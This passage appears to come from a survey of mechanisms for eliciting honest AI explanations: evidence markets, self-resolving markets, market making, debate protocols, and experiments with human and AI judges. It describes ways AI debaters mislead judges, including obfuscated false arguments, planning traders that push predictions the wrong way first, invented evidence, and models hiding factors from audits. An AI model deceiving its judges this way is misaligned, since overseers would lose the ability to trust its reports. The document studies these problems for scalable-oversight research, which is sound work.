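The supervisor also has to judge which rationales are good. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 55,463 forecasts with written rationales from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. A language model scored each rationale on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying a complex situation. The researchers combined these into one score, which correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The score was better at identifying weak forecasters than at identifying the best.

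On the rationales that people had rated, human ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with a forecast's accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model-based score. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of a rationale's length, although length had almost nothing to do with accuracy. A human supervisor who decides which rationales are good enough might therefore end up paying for length. In a second dataset, however, people did about as well as the score for single forecasts.

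The tournament encouraged rationales but did not require them. Its forecasters had little reason to imitate good reasoning, but experts paid according to such a score would have a reason to. The score also measures whether a rationale reads like those of accurate forecasters, not whether it lists the evidence the forecaster used.

### Paying for evidence separately

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, also try to elicit the reasons behind a forecast. They extend Hanson's market scoring rule and do not need a supervisor or her promise. Participants may submit a forecast, evidence or both. Hossain and colleagues describe the earlier mechanism as collecting only rationales, but its experts also report probabilities. The practical difference is that the new market is open to someone who has a good forecast but cannot explain it.

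The payment is a market scoring rule whose rate falls as good evidence accumulates. If *b* is the rate before a participant's submission and *b*′ the rate after it, she gets

*b*′ ln(her forecast) − *b* ln(previous forecast),

where each forecast means the probability it gave to what happened. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so lowering the rate from *b* to *b*′ raises her payment. Her expected payment splits into two parts. She gets *b* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her forecast and the previous one, plus (*b* − *b*′) times the *entropy* of her forecast, a measure of how uncertain it is.

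Suppose the rate is $100, the forecast is 70%, and a participant submits evidence that lowers the rate to $90 without changing the forecast. She gets $3.57 (−10 × ln 0.7) if the product succeeds and $12.04 (−10 × ln 0.3) if it fails, so she cannot lose money, and her expected payment is $6.11. At a forecast of 95%, the same evidence would earn her only about $2 on average, because evidence earns more when the market is less certain. The sponsor's total loss on a question with two outcomes is at most $100 × ln 2 = $69.

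Hossain and colleagues prove that, when the outcome is observable, participants do strictly best by reporting their true beliefs and submitting all their evidence. The proof allows for people withholding evidence, but assumes that submitting it requires no effort or expense and that nobody fabricates any. It also needs a quality measure that rises when someone adds useful evidence and doesn't change when they add anything false, irrelevant or repetitive. The strict incentive applies only to evidence that raises this measure.

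Hossain and colleagues considered using peer prediction to check the evidence, but rejected it because the checkers may also be traders. Someone who plans to trade later would want to reject all evidence, since every accepted piece lowers the rate she can earn. They instead use a language model as the judge and let participants stake money to challenge its decisions, though they acknowledge the judge remains a single point of failure. Their market pays strictly for honest reasons, unlike the deliberation mechanism, but only because it assumes someone can tell good evidence from bad.

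### Testing some of the reasons

If the judge can test even a few of the stated reasons, the incentive for honesty can become strict. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a language model how much each part of its input influenced its answer. In one example, the model predicts which of two candidates a manager will hire and rates the influence of factors such as the candidates' identity, lateness and experience. The judge changes one factor at a time and sees whether the answer changes. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" makes no difference, so the true influence of identity is 0. Removing the requirement to be punctual reverses the answer, so the true influence of lateness is 1.

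The judge scores each rating by the squared difference between the rating and the influence the judge measured. Honest ratings are strictly best if the judge chooses which factors to test without looking at the ratings and every factor has some chance of being tested. If the judge instead concentrates on the factors that the model rates as important, the model has an incentive to hide them. This is because a handful of tests gives a noisy estimate, so even an honest rating loses points whenever the judge checks it.

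Suppose two factors each have a true influence of 0.5, and the judge can test one of them, with three replacements. If the ratings decide which factor the judge tests, an honest model loses 0.083 points on average, while a model that hides both factors by rating them at zero avoids the test and loses nothing. If the judge picks the factor at random, the honest model still loses 0.083, but the model that hides both loses 0.333. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing at least some of the tested factors without regard to the ratings. When they explained the payoffs to five commercial models, the models almost always switched between hiding factors and reporting honestly as the rule for choosing which factor to test changed. This shows that the models can work out a payoff when it is described to them, but not that training on such scores would make them honest.

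This method tests only faithfulness, and a factor can influence an answer without being good evidence for it. The judge must also be able to ask the agent again with altered inputs. The firm cannot do this with its consultant because it cannot erase the repeat sales from her memory.

### When the forecast changes what happens

Even when payments depend on the outcome, a low forecast may lead the firm to cancel the product launch, and then it never finds out whether the forecast was right. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) cites a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm, who showed that a decision maker cannot rely on one agent's predictions to choose the best action every time. If an adviser wrongly predicts that the best option will fail, her error may never be discovered because the option is never tried. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* proposes scoring rules that reward an agent for directing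 a decision maker's attention to the information that matters for the choice. This works as a way to get honest explanations from AI systems if people can understand the information once the system has pointed it out.

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) proposes letting an adviser's report influence the decision but not the result that determines her pay. He calculates that if this separation is imperfect, the advantage of honest advice shrinks by at most 2*L*ε, where *L* is the largest difference the result can make to her pay and ε is the most her report can shift the result's probabilities. For example, suppose the result can change her fee by $100 and her report can shift its probability by five percentage points. If an honest report would be worth $30 more to her than any lie with perfect separation, it is still worth at least $20 more. The limit also applies when the result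 is another person's judgement, which an adviser can usually influence much more easily than a product's profits.

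## Settling payments when no outcome is ever revealed

A market scoring rule pays nobody until the outcome is known, and some outcomes are never known. If a firm launches a product with a large advertising campaign, for example, nobody will ever see how the product would have sold without it. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the outcome with a final forecast by someone who has read all the earlier ones and has further evidence. An agent earns money by moving the market's forecast closer to that final one.

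### Self-resolving markets

The market works as follows:

1. Agents arrive one at a time. Each reads the earlier forecasts, combines them with her own signal and reports a probability.
2. After each report, the market stops with a small fixed probability.
3. The last forecast before the stop becomes the *reference*, which takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last *k* agents get a flat fee. Every earlier agent gets *r* ln(*q*/*q*′) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*′)), where *r* is the reference, *q* her own forecast and *q*′ the one before it.

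Suppose an agent moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, and the market ends at 90%. She gets 0.9 × 0.336 − 0.1 × 0.511 = 0.25. If it ends at 30%, she loses 0.26.

The final agent has great power over everyone else's pay, but *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the random stop prevents her from exploiting it, because she learns that she was last only after she has reported. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) considers "market" a misnomer and classes the design as sequential peer prediction. It also warns that an ordinary market that settled on its own closing price would be a bubble with no fundamental value behind it. The self-resolving design avoids this only if the reference contains more information than the forecasts it is used to score.

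### Why an early stop rewards lying

The agents who set the reference have read the reports they are scoring, so a liar may mislead them. Srinivasan and colleagues give an extreme case. The forecast stands at 50%, and the first agent's signal can move her only to 49% or 99%. Suppose it moves her to 49%. If the next agent knows almost nothing and sets the reference, he will roughly repeat whatever she reports. She then earns about 0.64 by falsely reporting 99%, compared with practically nothing for honestly reporting 49%.

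The temptation fades as more agents with evidence of their own follow her. Suppose the forecast stands at 80% and each agent has a study that is right 70% of the time. A favourable study should raise the forecast to 90%, and an unfavourable one should lower it to 63%. An agent with a favourable study expects 0.039 from honesty however many agents follow, because on average she expects their forecasts to match her own belief. Pretending that her study was unfavourable would move the forecast further, and the table shows what she would expect from that lie:

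| Later agents, all honest | Expected payment for lying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.015 |
| 5 | −0.040 |
| 10 | −0.091 |

If the market scored everyone and stopped with probability 50% after each report, the lie would earn 0.047 on average, more than honesty. With a stopping probability of 10%, nine more agents would follow on average, and the lie would lose about 0.05. The flat fee removes the remaining incentive to lie, since nobody's score then depends on a reference only one or two steps away.

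### What the theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues make these assumptions:

- Agents share a common prior, reason by Bayes' rule and care only about their expected payment, and all of them know this about each other.
- Different signals always lead to different beliefs, so a reader can work out from a forecast what the forecaster saw.
- Signals are independent of each other once the truth is given.
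- Every agent's signal is at least slightly informative, and no single signal is overwhelming.

Only the last assumption goes beyond what theorists usually assume about prediction markets. Under these assumptions, honest reporting by everyone is a strict perfect Bayesian equilibrium if enough agents separate each scored forecast from the reference.

The proof limits how far an agent's report can pull the expected reference away from her true belief. For a signal with two possible values, the limit is

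¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × *c*ᵏ,

where η is the probability of the least likely signal and *c* measures how similar the signals look when the answer is yes and when it is no. For studies that are right 70% of the time, η is 0.3 and *c* is 2√(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.917. It takes 45 later agents to guarantee a pull of less than one percentage point. Far fewer are enough to make honesty strictly best, because an agent can only pass off one possible signal as another, and that is a large lie. The formula for this gives *k* = 6. To score about 50 agents on average, the market should then stop with probability 1/(50 + 6), or about 1.8%.

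Uninformative equilibria still exist, but they pay zero to every scored agent except the first, because repeating the previous forecast does not improve on it. The first agent's payment matters if agents can share money. If they all agree to report 99%, the first agent gets 0.64, close to the ln 2 ≈ 0.69 that a whole group of honest agents could expect to earn for settling the question.

Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* mentions a scientific replication project that took so long that the researchers settled its prediction markets at their final prices. We can learn little about self-resolving markets from this, because the participants believed they were trading in a regular one.

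### Adding reasons

In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan and colleagues sketch a version that also asks for rationales. It works like their deliberation mechanism, including the promise to ignore forecasts without a rationale, except that one person is both principal and supervisor. The process stops at random, and her last recorded belief takes the place of the outcome.

The sketch is one paragraph long and has no theorem. Srinivasan and colleagues have proved the self-resolving result for forecasts without rationales and, separately, the equilibrium of the deliberation mechanism when the outcome is observed. The two proofs are hard to combine because the first assumes that signals are independent given the truth, whereas rationales are useful only when experts' evidence overlaps.

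Overlap also limits how much later experts can correct. In the earlier example, where any two experts share half their evidence, each new expert adds half as much as the last. All the experts after the second together add at most 0.5 to the log-odds on average, however many there are. They would therefore never outweigh an invented finding worth 0.5, and lowering the stopping probability would not help.

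The principal can also have an incentive to misreport her belief. Experts' pay depends on her final belief, so she could often save money by recording one close to her initial belief. Srinivasan and colleagues require her to commit to recording her true belief.

### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) uses the same idea to train AI systems. A human judge has to answer a question, and two models play different roles:

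1. The *market maker* predicts what the judge will believe at the end.
2. The *trader* writes an argument meant to make the judge believe something as different as possible from that prediction.
3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again. The trader's reward is the distance the prediction moved.
4. The two repeat this until the predictions stop changing. The judge then reads all the arguments and answers, and the market maker's reward depends on how close its predictions were.

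After training, developers keep the market maker and discard the trader. A stable prediction of 80% should mean that no further argument would change the judge's mind, because the trader would have used any argument that could.

The trader must care only about its next move. Suppose it has facts that, presented together, would move the prediction from 50% to 90%, a change of 40 points. A trader that plans ahead could present the misleading facts first, pushing the prediction down to 20%, and then present the rest to bring it up to 90%, for a total movement of 100 points. Hubinger proposes checking the models for signs of planning over several steps, which he expects to be easier than checking how far ahead a plan reaches.

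Training may also fail to converge. Once the market maker predicts perfectly, the trader earns nothing, so it might do better by choosing its arguments unpredictably. Hubinger answers that the right kind of trader would not consider how its habits affect the market maker, but nobody has shown that training produces such a trader.

The judge must be able to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, which is demanding. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time and needs the sum of 1,024 numbers. In a zero-sum argument between two agents, she could keep halving the disputed part of the list until she reached a single addition, in about ten steps. With market making, she would have to check about a thousand additions. The trader could shorten the work by citing the market maker's own totals for the two halves, but the judge would then be relying on numbers she hasn't checked. Wrong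 answers can also support each other. For example, the false claims 2 + 5 = 8 and 8 − 5 = 2 each imply the other.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested the procedure on 16 language models, using five sets of two-choice questions about facts, common sense and ethics. In each trial, one model played both roles for up to ten rounds, and the researchers compared its last answer with its first. The Qwen models' accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on average, depending on the question set. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5, and both of OpenAI's open models did worse on four of the five sets.

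These results are weak evidence that the incentives work, because Gho and colleagues prompted the models rather than training them on a reward. They also used no separate judge, and some of the improvement may have come from answering again after more thought. They assumed that the trader argued in good faith, so they did not test what happens when it lies.

### Betting on which explanation a judge would pick

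Robin Hanson responded to the complaint that prediction markets give only numbers by proposing a way to get explanations from them. Anyone may submit an explanation of the market's forecast by posting a bond, and the winner gets a prize. Traders bet on which submission will win. At a random moment near the end, the organiser draws two submissions, each with a probability equal to its price, and a judge picks the better one. If the winner copied an earlier submission, the earlier author can challenge it and take the prize.

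An explanation priced at 60% has an 84% chance of being in at least one of the two draws. The judge makes only one comparison, however many people submit, so the organiser can pay for a careful one. The judge may make mistakes but must pick the better of two explanations more than half the time. Someone must also be able to recognise copies at a reasonable cost.

The market selects the explanation that traders expect the judge to like, which may be the most satisfying rather than the most accurate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Hanson that the scheme closely resembles a method for training AI systems on people's comparisons, apart from the rule against copying. He added that the scheme needs a trusted judge, and that in the long run people will want answers to questions no such judge can settle. Using later outcomes instead of a judge would also cause problems.

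### When later agents share the mistake

All these mechanisms fail if whoever settles the payments is wrong in the same way as the people being paid. Suppose a self-resolving market stands at 70%, and every later agent will read the same mistaken article and settle on 95%. One agent knows the article is wrong and believes the probability is 20%. If she reports 20% and the others ignore her, she loses 1.14, whereas reporting 95% would earn her 0.20. In an ordinary market that waited for the outcome, she would expect to earn 0.53 by reporting honestly.

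*Carroll Mechanisms* describes a similar case in which the population splits into two camps. A final agent from one camp may ignore the other camp's reports and rely on her own camp's beliefs. Everyone in the other camp is then paid according to beliefs they reject, however good their evidence. The theorem rules this out by assuming a common prior, but it is common in political and scientific disputes.

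Srinivasan and colleagues reply in *Tell Me Why* that misleading rationales should be hard to sustain, since later agents can correct them. The payments do reward corrections that last. An agent who lowers a mistaken 95% forecast to 20% earns 1.91 if it stays there, but loses 1.34 if it returns to 95%. Reporting 20% is therefore better than leaving the forecast alone only if she sees at least a 41% chance that her correction will last. Near that threshold, a report between 20% and 95% would earn her more.

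The reply therefore works only if a later agent has evidence independent of the mistaken source and expects to earn more than it costs her to find the mistake. The agents after her must also be able to recognise a good correction. A rationale helps because they can check the article themselves, whereas 20% with no explanation looks like an eccentric opinion. If they can't tell good corrections from bad ones, the same payments reward false corrections just as well.

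The market also has to last long enough. Suppose one agent in 20 can spot the mistake. With a stopping probability of 10%, the market has a 69% chance of closing before such an agent arrives. At 1.8%, the chance falls to 27%. In an open market, a trader with several accounts could submit some of the later reports herself, so those reports may not be independent. *Carroll Mechanisms* describes guaranteeing the *k* independent pieces of information as one of the tricky parts of letting anyone join.

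Market making relies on the same kind of correction. Hubinger would let the trader question a copy of itself saved when it wrote an earlier argument, and inspect that copy's internal workings. If this exposes a lie, the judge should disregard the earlier argument, and the trader earns a reward for the resulting shift in the prediction. Hubinger acknowledges that this may fail where people still find a false argument more convincing than a true one after hearing both.

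To protect the settlement from a shared mistake, a designer can place *k* trusted agents at the end of the market, an option Srinivasan and colleagues mention. The earlier agents then have a reason to report what the trusted agents will conclude, but this requires *k* honest people with independent knowledge of the question.

When there is no outcome, Hossain and colleagues instead settle their evidence market on the evidence itself. Their main example is a market on which of two language models is better at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. The market closes after a fixed number of pieces, and a lottery picks the winner, giving a better chance to the model that answered more questions correctly. The lottery limits what a trader can gain by withholding questions that would hurt her side. If she has 50 of 1,000 questions, the lottery can be set so that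 she cannot shift a model's chance of winning by more than five percentage points. With that setting, however, a model that gets 80% right beats one that gets 60% right only about 60% of the time. If all the traders overlook the same weakness in a model, their questions will miss it too, but anyone can read the questions afterwards and notice what they leave out.

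## Rewarding explanations that survive an opponent

A firm that cannot wait for better-informed agents could hire a second consultant to argue against the first one's explanation, and pay a $10,000 fee to whichever consultant its directors find more convincing. This is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing weak points in the other's argument.

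Debate still rewards agents for winning the judge's approval, and they can often win it with false claims that nobody challenges. An opponent helps only if false claims are easier to refute than to defend, and that depends mostly on what the judge can check.

### Narrowing an argument to one step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI system, Alice, has written a program too long for the judge to read, and another, Bob, looks for mistakes in it.

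1. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. Alice traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. Bob picks one step, a call to a software library, and says that the library doesn't behave as Alice claims.
4. Alice cites the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the program will run with a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.

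The judge now only has to look up a version number.

The same idea works for any long argument that Alice can split into parts. If her claim is false, at least one of the parts must be false too. Bob picks a false part, Alice splits it again, and they continue until the judge can check what is left. An argument with a million steps takes only 20 rounds if each round halves it. If Bob picks correctly every time, Alice loses. If her claim is true, she can make every part true, and Bob has no false part to pick.

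Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) state the condition formally in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*: Alice's answer is right exactly when she has an argument such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further argument, and so on until the judge accepts. A single adviser can convince a judge with limited time only of answers that have a short proof, such as the solution to a puzzle. Irving and colleagues proved that debate extends this to every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so that Bob always finds the false part, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong.

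### When the judge can check nothing

Suppose the firm's directors cannot check anything the consultants say, and know nothing about the product that the consultants don't also know. Each consultant can then use the same arguments whether the product is good or bad. Whatever rule the directors use to pick a winner, the consultants play the same zero-sum game in both cases, and each side can secure a fixed chance of winning. If the consultant who favours a launch can secure a 60% chance when the product is good, she can also secure 60% when it is bad, so the directors learn nothing about the product from the verdict.

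Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, reach a similar conclusion using a model in which the judge starts with some information about the question. They prove that purely competitive debate always has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the messages are unrelated to the truth. A rational judge ignores them and makes exactly as many mistakes as she would without a debate. This equilibrium is the counterpart of the uninformative equilibria in peer prediction. Because the proof concerns the worst equilibrium, it shows that competition alone does not guarantee an improvement. Chen and colleagues accept that debates can be informative and cite experiments in which they were.

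Real judges can do worse than they would by ignoring the messages. Chen and colleagues had pairs of language models debate whether GPT-4's answers contained mistakes, with the first debater's model also acting as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 100 that gives most weight to finding every mistake, GPT-4o-mini scored 82 alone and 25 after debates with DeepSeek-R1. In their transcripts of competitive debates, debaters often invented evidence and overstated their confidence.

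When the researchers told the debaters to cooperate instead, the same pair scored 82, no better than GPT-4o-mini alone. When the two models had similar ability, cooperating scored two to three points higher than the stronger model alone. In the theory behind this version, each debater's payoff is the mutual information between its message and the truth. A judge who doesn't know the truth cannot calculate that payoff, so the result supports a way of instructing models more than a rule for rewarding them.

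### A judge who knows a little

The outlook is better if the judge has information the speakers cannot see. Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who hears two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. Both want the judge to pick them, and she wants to pick the expert.

Suppose the question is how much money a product will make, and every amount from a $10 million loss to a $10 million profit is equally likely. The judge has a private estimate that is off by at most $5 million. Both speakers name a figure at the same time, and she rules out any figure more than $5 million from her estimate. If only one figure survives, she picks that speaker and learns the truth. In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert reports the true figure and the quack names a random one.

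When both figures survive, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert, so the judge does equally well picking either. How she breaks these ties determines whether the equilibrium holds. If she tossed a coin, the quack would always name a figure near zero, which survives 50% of the time, while a figure of $10 million survives only 25% of the time. She therefore favours extreme figures. If she picks the quack 42% of the time when his figure of zero survives, and 83% of the time when his figure of $10 million survives, every guess gives him the same 21% chance of winning. He then has no reason to prefer safe guesses, and the expert does best by telling the truth.

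In this example, the judge picks the expert 79% of the time and learns the true figure for certain 58% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other form of debate between the two speakers would help her identify the expert more often.

Their result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues, because the assumptions differ in several ways:

- The judge has a private estimate. A true figure always survives her check and a false one often doesn't, so the truth gives a speaker an advantage that clever wording cannot replace. If the quack could see her estimate, he would always name a figure that survives.
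- Only one speaker is informed, and neither has to defend an assigned position. The judge rewards knowledge, and the expert has no reason to argue for anything false.
- Hörner and Onuchic look for the best equilibrium, and Chen and colleagues for the worst. The game with the expert and the quack also has a babbling equilibrium, in which both speak at random and the judge picks at random.

The private estimate matters most, since without it the judge would have no way to tell a true figure from a false one.

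A judge may also be able to check any piece of evidence but not have time to check all of it. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) consider a politician who asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage helps productivity. One side can point to 32 historical cases and the other to 8, but the politician doesn't know which side has more. If he asks each side for one case, both can supply it. He can instead rank all the cases they might cite in random order, announce the ranking, and say that whoever cites the higher-ranked case wins. The side with 32 of the 40 cases then wins 80% of the time. This rewards the truth only if the side with more evidence is right and the politician can commit to an arbitrary ranking.

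### Obfuscated arguments

Narrowing can fail even if the judge checks the last step perfectly, because Bob may not be able to find the false part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an example by Beth Barnes, who called the problem *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell with a quick test that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to factor such numbers.

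Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying but not which range to challenge. If he guesses, she splits that range into ten and makes the same claim about the new ranges. He would have to guess correctly in every round, so Alice almost always wins with a claim that both debaters know is false. Obfuscated arguments also emerged on their own in Barnes's experiments.

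An earlier solution required Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. That protects Bob, but narrowing then saves much less work. In the programming example, she would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works.

### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what Bob has to do. Under their protocol, which they introduced in 2025 and corrected in July 2026, he never has to point to a mistake. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*:

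1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Her first payment is larger the more probability he gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false parts is, which implies a new probability for the whole claim. If Alice called his old estimate too high or too low, she gains the difference between the old figure and the new one if she predicted the direction correctly, and loses it if she didn't.
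4. Alice picks a part, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 with that part as the claim.
5. When they reach the last part, Alice again says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the judge then checks the part. Alice gains or loses the difference between the judge's verdict and Bob's estimate in the same way.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Later rounds have larger payments, so that an honest prover who catches Bob in an error earns more than she lost earlier.

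In the prime-number example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the flaw but that he does not know which, so each of Alice's ten claims has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If she cannot locate the flaw either, her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

However, Bob can use the same defence against an honest argument. If Alice presents a correct proof with 100 steps, he can say that exactly one of them is wrong and give each a 99% chance of being right. He then rejects the whole proof, but Alice can never show that his estimate for any step is off by more than one percentage point.

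The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. Bob cannot deny the claim without giving at least one supporting study a 25% chance of being wrong, an error large enough for Alice to exploit. For a proof in which every step must hold, ρ equals the number of steps.

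A judge who uses this protocol will reject some correct arguments, including most long proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the protocol only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

Their guarantee concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice first commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply to it. If almost all questions have stable arguments whose parts Alice can answer, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every such equilibrium. For this to hold, Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice.

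For ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, a guarantee of 95% accuracy holds only if the assumptions fail on at most about one question in 25,000. The bound on Bob's computation grows eightfold with every part that Alice adds to a round, so each round must have few parts. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs the strategy needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. The proof does not show whether training would find such a strategy.

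### Honesty as a dominant strategy

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument:

1. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on how the parts decide the claim, for example by majority.
2. Bob may show that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in a few parts, in which case Alice loses.
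3. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with probabilities that favour the parts that matter most, and the two repeat the process with that part.
4. The judge checks the last part. Alice wins if her answer was right.

Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a statistical method support it, and says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of picking a wrong one. He doesn't have to know which papers are bad, so hiding them among the good ones doesn't help her. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 of the papers support the method, a single bad one could overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He objects that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and she loses.

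*Fractional block sensitivity* measures sensitivity and is equivalent to ρ in the earlier protocol. Linear programming, a standard method, can calculate it and also gives Bob the probabilities for picking parts. If an argument's sensitivity is at most ρ in each of *d* rounds, he catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this probability is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the debate 293 times raises it to at least 99%. The judge checks one small claim per debate, or 293 in total, whereas checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements if every claim had 99 parts.

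Payments have to reflect how rarely a single debate catches a lie. If a false answer is worth $100 to Alice whether or not Bob catches her, one debate deters her only if losing costs her more than $6,400.

Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does. If Alice's claim is true and has a suitable argument, she wins for certain by being honest. If it is false, Bob is nearly certain to win by following the rules, given enough repetitions. This guarantee holds for each question separately, which matters to a firm with one product to launch. In the prover-estimator protocol, by contrast, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

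For the protocol to work, the judge must be able to tell whether the parts would settle the claim, for instance whether a majority of papers is good evidence for a statistical method. She must also be right about whichever part the debaters reach last. Alice must be able to answer every part correctly.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it relies only on the judge's answers to its questions. In the example with ρ = 4 and three rounds, any such protocol needs at least 63 judgements to be right 99% of the time. With ρ = 50, it needs more than 120,000. Debates about very sensitive arguments would therefore require some knowledge of how the judge reaches her verdicts.

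People make mistakes even on small questions, and Lechner and colleagues show that these mistakes can multiply when AI systems learn from debates. For any constant *m*, they construct problems that debaters can learn with at most *m* mistakes if the judge is perfect. If she gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *m* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels eventually add little more than *k* mistakes. They also describe problems that cooperating debaters can learn but opposing debaters never can, because opponents may never produce the arguments that would show them what the judge accepts.

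### Experiments with weaker judges

In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and others found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 did find benefits when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others found no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gains from training models to debate.

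Newer studies usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements:

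| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| People, science and technology | 41.3 | 57.6 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | not tested | not tested |

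Debate helped people in both studies, and consultancy didn't. The 16-point gain in the newer study probably overstates the benefit, because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group's final accuracy was nine points above the consultancy group's. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so confidence was a useful sign of accuracy.

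Results for AI judges were mixed. The small Gemma model's accuracy fell from 72% to slightly worse than guessing, while GPT-5.2 improved. Carro and colleagues also let groups of AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority. In groups of different models, judges in a wrong minority gave up theirs more often.

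Why does debate help some AI judges and not others? In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model solved a problem and a copy of it acted as critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's score compared with consultancy, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

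| Debater | Judge | Problems | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

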